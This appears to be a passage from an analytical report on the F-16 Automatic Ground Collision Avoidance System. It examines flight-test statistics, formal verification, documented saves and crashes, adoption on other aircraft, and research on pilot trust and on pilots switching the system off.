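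Griffin and colleagues make the narrower claim that the system could prevent all historic *gear-up* crashes. The easiest way to reconcile this with the 98 percent is to assume that the missing 2 percent had the gear down, but the numbers fit only loosely. Mayer counts 87 F-16s lost to CFIT since 1979, and 2 percent of 87 is fewer than two aircraft. Griffin and colleagues describe what the "majority" of past gear-down incidents had in common, which suggests there were more than two. The 1998 evaluation may have left out most gear-down crashes, or the later redesign may have covered a gear-up crash that the 1998 version would have missed.

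Both claims are weaker because the engineers used the accident record to design the tests and then to judge the result, which gave the system an advantage on those crashes that it will not have on new ones. Replaying a crash also requires assuming that the system is on and working, and that the pilot does not cancel the recovery.

### How much 1,670 successes can prove

Suppose that every recovery has the same unknown probability *p* of failing, and that the outcome of one recovery tells us nothing about the next. The probability of 1,670 successes in a row is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 1,670 times. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set that probability to 5 percent:

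*(1 − p)^1,670 = 0.05*

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,670) ≈ 3/1,670 ≈ 0.0018*

The upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.18 percent, or one failure in 557 recoveries, at 95 percent confidence. It would be 0.19 percent with 1,600 recoveries and 0.15 percent with 2,000, so the disagreement over the count makes little difference.

The assumption of independence matters much more. The team flew the same test aircraft at a small number of sites in California, often repeating a dive with slightly less margin each time. If the software handles a dive at Warlock Peak correctly, it will very probably handle a nearly identical one correctly too. If every ten recoveries gave only as much information as one independent trial, the upper bound would rise to 1.8 percent. The planned software changes during the campaign also make it doubtful that *p* stayed constant.

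Even with independence, the bound applies only to conditions like those in the tests. An error in the terrain data for part of another country, or a rare combination of load and speed, could make failure almost certain under those conditions without affecting any flight at Edwards.

A recovery that works at least 99.8 percent of the time is excellent for a pilot who would otherwise die. Showing that the system will "do no harm" takes much stronger evidence, because a fault that causes a crash can occur during any hour of flying. Hobbs and colleagues cite commercial aviation's threshold for "extremely improbable" failures, which is one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this rate by flying alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 640 F-16s, each flying 300 hours a year, would need more than 15,000 years to fly that many hours.

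### Proving properties of a model

Mathematical proof can avoid the sampling problem because it covers every case in a range, but it requires a precise statement of what the system must do. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *verification*, checking that the system meets its requirements, from *validation*, checking that it meets the user's needs. A proof can help with verification, but finding out whether a fly-up annoys a pilot on a strafing run is partly validation and requires asking the pilot.

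Some requirements translate easily into logic. Much simplified, the generalised F-16 requirements from Hobbs and colleagues allow a fly-up to start only under these conditions:

*recovery requested AND supporting systems healthy AND not refuelling AND angle of attack within limits AND enough speed AND landing gear up*

Each of the six conditions is either true or false, so there are only 64 combinations. A computer can check that the software starts a fly-up in exactly one of them. Real software also has to handle conditions that change during a recovery, but the same approach works.

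The aircraft's motion is much harder, because height, speed and attitude vary continuously. Hobbs and colleagues write a safety requirement as a quantity that must never become negative. For ground collisions, it could be:

*φ(x) = height above the mapped ground − buffer ≥ 0*

Here *x* stands for everything that describes the aircraft's state. Satisfying this now is not enough. An aircraft 200 feet above the buffer in a vertical dive satisfies it, but nothing can stop it from hitting the ground. Hobbs and colleagues therefore define a smaller *safe set*, written C_S, which the aircraft never leaves once it is inside:

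*if x(t₀) is in C_S, then x(t) is in C_S at every later time t*

The safe set depends on the controller. If the fly-up is the only escape, the aircraft has to stay in states from which a fly-up would work. Engineers have to prove that it would work from every such state, and that the monitor always acts before the aircraft leaves them.

Researchers outside the programme cannot attempt this with the real software, so *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018) provides a public benchmark as a substitute. It uses F-16 simulation models like those in published studies and books. The controller that flies the automatic manoeuvres is a *finite-state machine*, meaning it is always in one of a few modes and switches when a condition holds. For example, a recovery controller might roll the aircraft until the wings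 are nearly level and then switch to pulling up. The benchmark includes pass-fail specifications based on the aircraft's flight limits and the range in which the model is valid.

The combination is difficult to verify because the aircraft's equations of motion are nonlinear and a tiny difference in the starting state can change when the controller switches modes. Heidlauf and colleagues offered the model as "a starting point" and a challenge to other researchers. Their paper does not prove that the F-16 is safe.

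Later work on ground collision avoidance, including Altunkaya and Özkol's, has also relied on simulation. Simulation is good at finding failures, but it cannot rule out failures in conditions between those of the simulated dives.

A proof on the benchmark would verify a simplified model of the F-16. It would not cover the stored terrain map, the integrity monitors or the program running in the flight control computers. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees become invalid when the real system deviates significantly from its model. They recommend building the uncertainty into the model, so that a proof has to hold, for example, for a 4.5 g pull as well as a 5 g one. For the software in the aircraft, the evidence came from flight tests, from the safety-of-flight standards that applied to the coupler, and eventually from use. The squadron was still testing fixes for problems found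 in the field in 2016, according to Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.

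## Counting the saves and the crashes not prevented

The main evidence from service is a running count of saves, the fly-ups that investigators judge to have prevented a crash. The best-documented save happened over Arizona on 5 May 2016. The Air Force declassified the head-up display video that September, and both the student and the instructor have described the flight.

### The Arizona save, call by call

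The student, call sign Ocho, came from an allied air force and was practising dogfight turns with Major Luke O'Sullivan of the Arizona Air National Guard. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit quotes Ocho as remembering the start of the turn and then nothing until waking up. Ocho usually got tunnel vision in hard turns, but didn't get that warning this time. According to The Aviationist, the turn reached 8.4 g and the engine was in full afterburner, so the aircraft sped up as its nose fell. Jaros reproduces a timed account of the dive, and Shapiro gives the lowest altitude.

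| Event | Altitude | Speed | Dive angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocho faints in the turn | 17,000 ft | over 400 knots | – |
| O'Sullivan's first call of "two, recover" | 12,320 ft | 587 knots | almost 50 degrees |
| Second call, two seconds later | 10,800 ft | 613 knots | 55 degrees |
| Third call, about two seconds later, as the fly-up begins | 8,760 ft | 652 knots | about 55 degrees |
| Lowest point | under 4,400 ft | – | level |

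Ocho woke to the calls, was confused for about a second, then saw the ground and pulled. By then the fly-up had begun. O'Sullivan watched the jet climb away without knowing whether the student or the software had recovered it. He found out from the head-up display tape after they landed.

Ocho did wake up, but without the fly-up, a second of confusion followed by a roll to wings level would very likely have taken too long. The aircraft was losing about 900 feet a second when the recovery started, and Hobbs and colleagues put its lowest point less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Even if the clearance was close to 3,000 feet, a delay of a little over three seconds would have used it up. The real margin was probably much smaller, because Burns's figures imply that the system acts when a pilot has less than a second left, and some of the clearance came from Ocho's own pull.

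### Other saves and who confirms them

SteveC's forum post *Ground Collision Avoidance System ‘Saves’ First F-16*, which reproduces an Aviation Week report, dates the first save to 10 November 2014, less than two months after installation began. The aircraft was believed to be flying from Jordan and attacking a ground target in Syria. The Air Force acknowledged the save but did not confirm those details.

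Two later saves resemble the Arizona one. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* describes F-16 pilots who fainted at 15,800 feet in January 2020 and at 17,000 feet that July. Both regained consciousness during the fly-up and helped pull the aircraft up, but the Air Force Safety Center concluded that they would have pulled up too late on their own.

The Safety Center also counts three saves of the F-22, a stealth fighter whose simpler version of the system uses a preset minimum altitude. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* gives the details. With the pilot who wrote to AFRL after a save over the Mediterranean, the publicly described cases besides Arizona are:

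| Date | Aircraft and place | Cause | Recovery | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2014 | F-16, reportedly Syria | – | – | SteveC |
| Around New Year 2015 | F-16, Mediterranean | – | – | Pilot's letter |
| 6 December 2016 | F-22, Gulf of Mexico | Spatial disorientation | Pilot pulled up after a warning; lowest point 1,430 ft | Popular Science |
| 23 January 2020 | F-16, Nevada | G-LOC | Fly-up at about 2,600 ft above ground | Popular Science |
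| June 2020 | F-22, Alaska | Spatial disorientation on instruments | Fly-up while inverted; recovered about 2,600 ft above ground | Popular Science |
| 16 July 2020 | F-16, Nevada | G-LOC | Fly-up at about 4,000 ft above ground | Popular Science |
| 2 March 2021 | F-22, Pacific | Pilot searching for the other aircraft | Fly-up at 4,520 ft; lowest point 1,730 ft | Popular Science |

In three of the five F-16 saves, including the one in Arizona, the pilot had blacked out, which is probably not typical. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) lists spatial disorientation as the most common cause across both aircraft types, so many of the undescribed saves presumably involved disoriented pilots.

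Officials disagree about the F-22 cases. The Safety Center and the F-22 programme office reviewed and accepted all three. A Pentagon safety office looked at the mishap reports and pilot interviews and accepted only the Alaska event. Lockheed Martin follows that office's judgement. The company normally analyses F-16 activations itself, but it told Popular Science that too little of the F-22's onboard data was available to do the same.

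The 2016 case is the weakest, because the software only sounded a warning and the pilot flew the recovery. The Safety Center counted it because the disoriented pilot would probably have gone below the 1,000-foot floor or hit the water without the alert. But the published numbers don't fit that account well. The aircraft was descending at 9,400 feet per minute, or about 157 feet per second, when the warning sounded at 1,540 feet, and it bottomed out only 110 feet lower. Stopping the descent in that distance takes a pull of about 4.5 g from the instant of the alert, which leaves the pilot no time to react, so either the pilot had already started to pull or the figures are rough.

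The 2021 case did involve a fly-up, but the preset floor makes it hard to know whether the aircraft would have crashed without it. At 42 degrees nose-down and about 800 miles per hour, the aircraft was losing nearly 800 feet per second. It bottomed out 1,730 feet above the ocean, so a pilot who noticed the dive and started the same recovery about two seconds later might still have missed the water. The F-16 system waits longer before pulling up, so its saves are more convincing evidence of a prevented crash.

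### Thirteen pilots and twelve aircraft

Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, told a defence technology conference on 2 December 2026 that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported his figures, along with a sale of the system that he announced at the conference. The figures match the totals on Lockheed Martin's website. Earlier counts come from the company, as quoted by Defence Blog and Popular Science, and from AFRL.

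| Date of count | Pilots | F-16s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | 4 | 4 | Thuloweit, Shapiro |
| Undated | 10 | 9 | Defence Blog |
| After July 2020 | 11 | 10 | AFRL, Popular Science |
| Undated | 12 | 11 | AFRL |
| April 2022 | – | 12 | The Aviationist |
| December 2026 | at least 13 | 12 | NEWSru.co.il |

The system has saved one more pilot than aircraft, most likely because one of the saved F-16s was a two-seater with both seats occupied. The two numbers were equal in August 2016 and have differed by one in every later count that gives both, so the two-seater was probably saved after the Arizona flight.

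The 2022 entry is doubtful. That spring, Popular Science reported that Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving 11 pilots in F-16s, which is inconsistent with 12 aircraft. The Aviationist may have used a separate Air Force count or added up the figures differently.

The count of F-16s saved reached ten in the system's first six years but rose by only two in the six years after July 2020. At the earlier pace, it would have risen by about ten. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the slowdown, particularly since many aircraft did not yet have the system at the start of the first period. Pilots may be getting into fewer dangerous dives, or the fleet may be flying less. Officials may also be repeating an old total, and Galaor's "at least" allows for a higher one.

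### From saves to an effect on the crash rate

To count a save, investigators have to establish that the aircraft was about to hit the ground and that the pilot would not have acted in time. A blackout alone is not enough, because pilots often faint and survive without any help from software. The Safety Center told Popular Science of eight G-LOC events in fiscal year 2020, down from 12 the year before. The eight events involved trainers as well as fighters, and Auto GCAS activated in only two of them, yet there were no injuries and no damaged aircraft.

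The F-16 system's design removes much of the doubt about whether a crash would have happened. A fly-up that starts with less than a second to spare is strong evidence that a crash was close. The remaining uncertainty is whether the pilot was about to pull up. An unconscious pilot was not, so the cases of G-induced loss of consciousness (G-LOC) are solid. A distracted pilot might have looked up half a second later, so investigators have to rely partly on that pilot's own account.

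Counting every saved pilot as a death prevented may overstate the number of deaths prevented. Between 1992 and 2004, F-16 mishaps involving controlled flight into terrain killed about 0.7 people per aircraft lost. The Air Force's forecast of 10 lives and 14 aircraft saved has about the same ratio, so its analysts evidently expected some pilots to survive without the system. At that rate, saving 12 aircraft would have prevented eight or nine deaths, rather than one for each of the 13 pilots saved. The true figure could be higher if saves tend to involve pilots who could not have ejected.

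Even so, the system has done well against that forecast, which covered the remaining service life of the Air Force's F-16s. After 12 years it has saved 12 of the forecast's 14 aircraft, worth roughly $450 million at the forecast's average of about $38 million each. This does not show that the crash rate fell, however, because a count of saves leaves out the crashes that still happened.

For that, one would compare CFIT losses per flight hour before and after 2014:

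*rate ratio = (CFIT losses ÷ flight hours, with the system) ÷ (CFIT losses ÷ flight hours, without it)*

The public data do not allow this calculation. They include neither the hours flown by F-16s with and without the system nor a complete count of ground collisions in each group. Mapes faced the same gap in 2003.

The number of saves can still be roughly checked against the old crash rate. The Air Force averaged 2.6 F-16 CFIT mishaps a year between 1992 and 2004. The 640 aircraft eligible for the system in 2014 made up about three-fifths of its F-16s, if the 400 older jets that Griffin and colleagues counted were the rest. Three-fifths of the old crash rate is 1.6 a year, and the system made about 1.7 saves a year until July 2020. If investigators had counted many harmless dives as saves, the saves should have far outnumbered the expected crashes. The fleet was larger in the 1990s, however,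 so the expected number for 640 aircraft is probably below 1.6 and the match less close than it appears.

Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at AFRL, has said that Auto GCAS "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the Air Force's later-build F-16s. A long run without such losses would support this, but losses can also stop for other reasons. According to Price, the Air Force had lost an average of one F-16 a year to mid-air collisions, then lost none for about four years after 2016. It had not fielded an automatic system to prevent mid-air collisions, so something else, perhaps only luck, accounted for the improvement. The same could be true of part of any fall in ground collisions.

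### Crashes since 2014

Some of the crashes that Auto GCAS did not prevent involved aircraft without the system. In others the system may have been inactive, and some accidents were of a kind it does not cover. Only a fly-up that started but failed to prevent a crash would be evidence against the recovery maneuver itself.

The Michigan crash of 8 December 2020 belongs in the first group. Captain Durwood Jones of the Wisconsin Air National Guard died on a night training mission. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 245458* identifies the aircraft as a Block 30 F-16C, one of the older jets with analog flight controls. At the time, the Air Force did not expect to start fitting them with Auto GCAS until early 2022. According to Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha*, Jones lost satellite navigation data shortly after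 take-off and decided to realign the navigation system in flight. Auto GCAS might not have helped even if the aircraft had carried it, because the system stops operating when its navigation data is unreliable.

The Thunderbirds crash of 4 April 2018 is harder to classify and matters more. Major Stephen Del Bagno, a pilot in the Air Force's display team, was practising over Nevada when he blacked out in a split-S, a half roll to inverted followed by a pull down through a half loop. Air Combat Command's *Summary of Facts and Statement of Opinion* gives G-LOC as the cause. The board president also found that negative g earlier in the manoeuvre had reduced both Del Bagno's tolerance to the positive g that followed and the effectiveness of his straining, the muscle and breathing technique that keeps blood in the head. The aircraft hit the ground 57 degrees nose-low and banked 89 degrees left.

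The Pahrump Valley Times article *Air Force Thunderbirds pilot blacked out before fatal crash in Nevada* reports the board's finding that Del Bagno seemed to regain consciousness about a second before impact and tried to pull back on the stick. At that dive angle, no safe recovery was possible below 2,300 feet. The pilots saved over Nevada in 2020 also regained consciousness and pulled back on the stick, but their aircraft were already recovering. This contrast makes the Safety Center's judgement about them more credible.

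Aviation Safety Network lists Del Bagno's aircraft as a Block 52, a later-build version eligible for Auto GCAS. The cause and contributing factors named by the board concern the pilot's physiology and do not establish whether this aircraft had the system or whether it was active. This matters greatly for Price's claim. If the aircraft lacked the system, the crash is one more argument for installing it, but if the system was working, it failed in the kind of accident it was built to prevent.

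It is also uncertain how to count the two deaths in late 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spatial Disorientation Led to Fatal F-16 Crash* reports that the board found LaCourse was disoriented and had lost sight of the lead aircraft. Auto GCAS should be good at preventing such a crash, but not every eligible aircraft had it yet. By early 2015 the Air Force had installed it on more than 440 of 631 later-build F-16s, and most of the rest were waiting at one base in Arizona. Dubois was on approach to landing, and the system is on standby if the landing gear is down.

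None of these accounts describes a fly-up that began and then failed to clear the ground. That is encouraging, but the accounts cover only four crashes, and for at least one of them it is still unclear whether a fly-up failed in this way.

The public accounts of the system in service also do not describe a fly-up that caused a crash. One would most expect a fly-up to cause harm in formation flying. Jaros quotes an F-16 test pilot who had a few unnecessary fly-ups in close formation or during steep air-to-air manoeuvring and easily cancelled them with the paddle switch.

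A lack of reports is much better evidence that the system has caused no crashes than that it has caused no near misses. The Air Force investigates the loss of a fighter and publishes a report, but it took more than five years to disclose the F-22 event of 2016, which it considered a success, and it would have even less reason to publicise a bruised pilot or a close pass. For crashes, the reasoning that bounded the failure rate in the flight tests also gives a useful limit. If the system has caused none, the expected number over the period could still be as high as three at 95 percent confidence. That is well below the 12 aircraft saved, so on this evidence the benefit exceeds the harm even in a pessimistic case.

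### Adoption beyond the F-16

The F-35 was the next large fleet to get the system. Lockheed Martin finished flight-testing it on the aircraft in 2018, and fielding began in 2019. NAVAIR's *Auto-GCAS team integrates life-saving system on F-35, wins Collier trophy* describes a test flight through West Virginia that June, when the pilot checked for false warnings by flying as low as an operational mission would require. By 2021, 98 percent of the F-35s in the Air Force and Air National Guard had the software. The F-35 programme office expects it to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of a fleet of more than 3,200 aircraft. No published save total includes an F-35 yet.

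The US Navy moved more slowly. Its Super Hornets and Growlers, the electronic warfare version of the same aircraft, had only a terrain warning system. In its 2019 defence authorisation act, Congress called on the Navy to improve the aircraft's safety, with little result for several years. In October 2024 a Growler hit the ground near Mount Rainier in Washington State, killing both crew members. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reports that the Navy then asked for $18 million in its 2026 budget to start work on an automatic system. The Navy acknowledged that the technology could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over the previous two decades.

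The Navy is adapting the warning system already in its Super Hornets and Growlers rather than simply copying the F-16 software. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reported that a notice of 10 November 2025 asked industry for changes to the flight control computer and the computers that hold the digital map, so that the warning system could command a recovery. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reported that the work would go ahead on both types.

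The Marine Corps had already developed a version for its older Hornets, also by automating the existing terrain warning system. It levels the wings, pulls up and returns control at a safe altitude. Two Navy test squadrons divided the testing much as the F-16 teams had. One made 32 flights to test dives and recoveries, while the other made 16 over desert and mountains to check for false activations. They made another 16 flights before finishing in November 2025, and the Navy's weapons test centre expected to field the system in 2026. Canada and Australia plan upgrades for their own F/A-18s, and the US Air Force has disclosed work on the F-15 fighter and the T-7 trainer.

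Israel is the latest F-16 operator to buy the system. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported on 2 December 2026 that the defence ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to install it on the air force's F-16s. Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) names Lockheed Martin as the supplier.

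## Measuring whether pilots trust it and leave it on

Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, as some did with the earlier warning equipment, so the number of crashes it prevents depends on whether they leave it on as well as on the software. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation from a society of air safety investigators, describes "fierce resistance from the pilot community", despite the lives the system could save.

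A simple formula gives an idea of what switching off costs. The *risk ratio* is collision risk with the system divided by collision risk without it. Consider only the dives that would end in a crash if nothing intervened. Let *u* be the share of them that happen with the system on, *e* the share of those that it stops, and *k* the number of such dives per flight hour compared with before the system arrived:

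*risk ratio = k × (1 − u × e)*

If pilots fly as they did before, *k* is 1. If the system also prevents 90 percent of crashes, as Doby forecast, leaving it on all the time cuts the risk to a tenth. But if pilots switch it off for a tenth of their flying hours, and a third of the dangerous dives happen in those hours, the risk ratio rises to 0.4, or four times as many crashes as with the system always on. The total time off therefore matters less than the kind of flying pilots do during it.

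### Test pilots and engineers before fielding

Psychologists usually define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone or something else. For an F-16 pilot, that means letting software take the controls close to the ground. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes a study of trust in Auto GCAS led by Nhut Ho, an engineering professor at California State University, Northridge, from 2012 to 2014. Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at AFRL, and several NASA researchers also worked on it.

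*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, describes the test pilots in this study. The 14 men and one woman had all flown with the system and had worked with it for a median of 2.5 years. They filled in an online questionnaire and gave follow-up interviews, and the researchers watched test missions and joined the pilots at conferences and meals. Lyons and colleagues also report on 15 test pilots at Edwards, apparently the same people, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

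The pilots cared most about false alarms. They said Auto GCAS did not activate sooner than they would have pulled up themselves, which made them trust it not to interfere with a mission. They also liked its reliability, the chevrons that warn of a coming fly-up, and the manoeuvre itself, because it was much like the recovery they had learned in training. Most pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers and managers, and pilots said their good opinion of the team had made them trust the system before they flew it.

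The pilots were a favourable group to ask because they had spent years helping to develop the system. Contacts at the test centre and NASA helped recruit them, and Skoog, the system's longest-serving advocate, co-authored both papers. A squadron pilot who had just received a software update could reasonably feel differently.

Some of the interview findings are only opinions about other people. The test pilots thought the younger "Nintendo" generation would accept automation more readily than older pilots, and a few expected pilots from more conformist cultures to rely on it more. The study could not test the idea about culture because all 15 pilots were born in the United States.

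The engineers' answers were similar. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 15 engineers, 12 of whom also gave interviews. On a ten-point scale of automation, 80 percent of the engineers chose level 7 as the highest they would be comfortable with, compared with 65 percent of the pilots. At that level, the computer does the whole job and then has to tell the human what it did.

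Niedober and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the engineers understood what pilots needed. But in the survey, only 46 percent of the engineers (about seven people) chose level 7 when asked to guess the pilots' answer, so many of them did not know that the pilots mostly wanted the same thing they did.

### Squadron pilots from 2015 to 2018

For the next study, researchers planned visits to squadrons at bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea, and sent out a large survey in April 2015. Installation had begun seven months earlier, so the survey could not measure what squadron pilots thought before the system arrived.

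*Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises three years of results. The team sampled about 500 F-16 pilots in all, plus 70 F-22 pilots whose answers are not in the summary.

| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, "moderate at best" | Moderate to high | "Very high and universal" |
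| Activation rate | about 10% | about 20% | about 34% |

The activation rate seems to be the share of pilots who had experienced at least one activation. It does not separate saves from nuisances.

The rise in trust is probably real, since both the surveys and the interviews show it and the change is large. It is hard to tell how large, because Lyons gives descriptions of trust instead of scores. The number of survey responses also fell by almost half. If pilots who disliked the system were more likely to stop answering, trust would seem to rise even if nobody changed their mind. Some pilots may also have been reluctant to criticise the system to researchers who worked for their own service, which was promoting it.

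*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) gives a more positive account of the first-year interviews, reporting that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it "appropriately". This doesn't necessarily contradict Lyons, because moderate trust was a sensible response to a new system with a short service record, and Ho and colleagues include "healthy skepticism" among the factors that shaped pilots' trust.

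### What raised and lowered trust

In the first year, pilots' trust in the system was related to how well they thought it performed, how much benefit they saw in it, and how much they expected automation in general to work perfectly. These correlations don't establish cause. Pilots may trust the system because of its benefits, or see more benefits because they already trust it.

Pilots talked about the saves. An early one raised trust in the first year, and Lyons calls the Arizona student's save, with its video, the "tipping point" in the second. By the third year the video was "kind of legendary", understandably, since anyone who flies the F-16 can imagine blacking out in that turn. But one save is almost no evidence of how often the system interrupts a pilot who is in full control, and those interruptions were the main objection to it.

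Over the same period, pilots also came to understand the system better, and squadrons added it to their training. Instructors had pilots practise with the Pilot Activated Recovery System, which let them feel the automatic recovery without first getting into danger. Some also used it on operational flights, and Lyons reports that this increased their trust in Auto GCAS. Without a group of pilots who had the training but never saw the video, nobody can say how much each contributed.

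Early faults lowered pilots' trust, or at least made them unsure. Few pilots knew much about the system in the first year, and both good and bad stories went around the squadrons. Lyons found that the explanation for a fault mattered a great deal. Ho and colleagues report that pilots tended to blame hardware, which let them keep their confidence in the design. This is reassuring only if the hardware was at fault. A pilot who blames a loose component for a prediction error will trust the system too much on the next flight.

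Attitudes to crashes also hindered the programme. Koltai and colleagues heard the phrase "CFIT weeds out the weak", and found that some decision makers still believed good pilots do not crash and so do not need the system. Combat equipment also tended to get money before safety equipment. The programme's supporters responded by presenting Auto GCAS as an improvement to combat as well as safety. This may have helped with funding, but it also made avoiding interference more important, because a system that disrupts an attack is hard to present as a combat improvement.

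Squadron pilots started out doubtful of Auto GCAS and saw plenty of early errors, but they came to trust it. Their trust kept rising in the second year, even as they grew more worried about a new source of nuisances. This is surprising under the usual theory. Hobbs and Li write that people generally begin by assuming automation is perfect and lose trust quickly when it makes a mistake, and they cite a pilot who thought a single mistake would probably make pilots switch the system off. Ho and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that activations did not harm the system's reputation.

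One likely reason is that pilots could predict what the system would do and override it. According to Lyons, by the third year they understood the nuisance problem, knew when to expect it and knew a fix was coming. An unwanted fly-up is much easier to forgive if the pilot saw the chevrons closing and can cancel it with a switch on the stick.

### How often pilots switched it off

There is little evidence on how often pilots turn the system off. Lyons reports that some units flew with it off in the first year, and that pilots turned it off for formation flights and "BDC". BDC probably means battle damage checks, in which one pilot flies close to another aircraft to inspect it. The summary doesn't give the number of units or hours involved, and it doesn't mention pilots turning the system off in later years. They may have stopped, or the researchers may have had less to say about it.

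Switching the system off in close formation makes some sense, given the risk of a needless fly-up beside another aircraft, but a pilot may forget to switch it back on before the next dogfight or low-level run. It is more worrying that whole units flew with it off, because their pilots went without its protection in every kind of flying and had little chance to find out whether their doubts were justified.

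Leaving Auto GCAS switched on is not good evidence of trust either. In Giardina's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*, Lyons gives the example of a driver who uses a car's cruise control and so evidently trusts it. But a driver has to choose to use cruise control, while Auto GCAS works in the background. A pilot might leave it on because of squadron policy, or because it has never got in the way.

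### Whether pilots lean on it

Pilots could also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who believes it will always work could fly more aggressively, or use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they can get. The design assumes that pilots fly as they did before they had the system.

The usual reply is that Auto GCAS gives pilots very little to rely on. An autopilot can do a pilot's work for hours, so the pilot has an obvious reason to stop paying attention. Auto GCAS acts only when less than a second remains, and its violent recovery ends whatever the pilot was doing, so nobody would choose to end every dive with it. A pilot who waited for it would also have almost no time to respond if it failed to act.

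This is a good argument against using the fly-up as a convenience, but it is weaker for strafing, where a pilot has something to gain from waiting. Gray puts the normal margin on low-angle strafing runs at 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, while Burns says the system acts with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. A pilot who usually leaves 2 seconds could gain 1.2 to 1.75 seconds by waiting for the fly-up. At 400 knots, that brings the aircraft roughly 800 to 1,200 feet closer to the target, where the gun is more accurate.

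The argument also doesn't account for the chevrons. On the 1998 aircraft they appeared about five seconds before a fly-up, early enough for pilots to use them as a guide while flying. Ho and colleagues found that this cue could change how pilots flew on operations, and by the third year squadrons had built the chevrons into strafing training and operations. The chevrons could make strafing safer if pilots use them to pull up before a fly-up becomes necessary, but they could also encourage pilots to press closer than they used to. Either way, the assumption that pilots would fly as before no longer holds for strafing.

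A third kind of reliance has no immediate drawback for the pilot. A pilot who knows the system is there might check the altitude slightly less often in a dogfight, without deciding to depend on it.

If pilots were getting into more dangerous dives, activations should have become more frequent. The share of pilots with an activation rose from 10 to 34 percent, but it would have risen anyway as they flew more hours. With a constant chance of 10 percent a year, about 19 percent would have had one after two years and 27 percent after three. The observed 34 percent is somewhat higher, but chance could easily produce that gap among 77 pilots. The figures show no clear sign of greater risk-taking, but they are too rough to rule it out.

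None of these studies compares how close pilots flew to the ground before and after getting the system, but the formula shows how much worse their flying would have to become to cancel its benefit. If the system stops 90 percent of crashes and is always on, pilots would have to get into ten times as many dangerous dives. If it is switched off for a third of those dives, two and a half times as many would be enough. Overconfidence is therefore most dangerous in a squadron that often switches the system off, particularly if pilots forget that it is off.

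Developers could test this directly, because the software already calculates how close the aircraft is to needing a fly-up. They could run the software silently for a few months before switching on the automatic recovery, and record the smallest margin on each strafing run. A drop in those margins after the recovery is switched on would be much better evidence than pilot interviews.

### What a developer should measure

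According to Lyons, people knew very little about activations outside the test programme when the field study began. The researchers passed activation data and pilots' complaints to the engineers, who used them to improve the system. A developer starting now could collect three measurements from the first day.

One measure is the number of nuisance activations per flight hour, but estimating it takes far more flying than a test squadron can provide. At the test squadron's rate of three in 1,000 hours, more than four-fifths of pilots flying 200 hours a year would have at least one within three years. Only about a third of squadron pilots reported an activation of any kind. If they flew 200 hours a year with the system on for three years, that fits a rate of about 0.7 activations per 1,000 hours, less than a quarter of the test squadron's figure. The true rate would be higher if some pilots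 were new or their units flew with the system off, because they would have had fewer hours with it on.

Recorded data would settle the question fairly quickly. Sixty nuisances are enough to estimate the rate to within about 25 percent. Even at 0.7 per 1,000 hours, a fleet of 640 aircraft flying 300 hours each per year would record that many in under six months. The developer should calculate the rate separately for strafing, low-level flying, formation and air combat, because the average could be low even if the system were unusable in one of them.

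Researchers also have to report how long the system is switched off, again by type of flying, alongside nuisances per hour. If pilots turn the system off for strafing, nuisances per hour will fall and the system will seem to have improved. The aircraft should record each time the pilot turns the system off and on again, and researchers should ask why. A pilot who turns it off for a damage check and forgets to turn it back on needs a reminder in the cockpit, while one who turns it off because of repeated fly-ups needs better software.

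Trust before and after a pilot's first activation is the hardest to measure, because first activations are rare. Only about 10 percent of pilots have one each year, so a developer would have to survey 500 pilots in advance, roughly as many as Lyons's team sampled in its whole study, to catch 50 first activations in a year. Each pilot should answer the same questions soon after the activation, and again once engineers have explained what caused it. Pilots who had no activation should answer them at the same times for comparison, since trust in the F-16 system was rising across the squadrons anyway.

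## Building a certification case for civil aircraft

The Air Force fielded Auto GCAS while many pilots still doubted it, and engineers then used their complaints to improve the software. A company that wants to sell such a system for private aircraft has to convince the regulator before the first customer flies with it. In July 2024 the FAA published the contractors' study by LeClair and colleagues, which lays out a roadmap for making that case.

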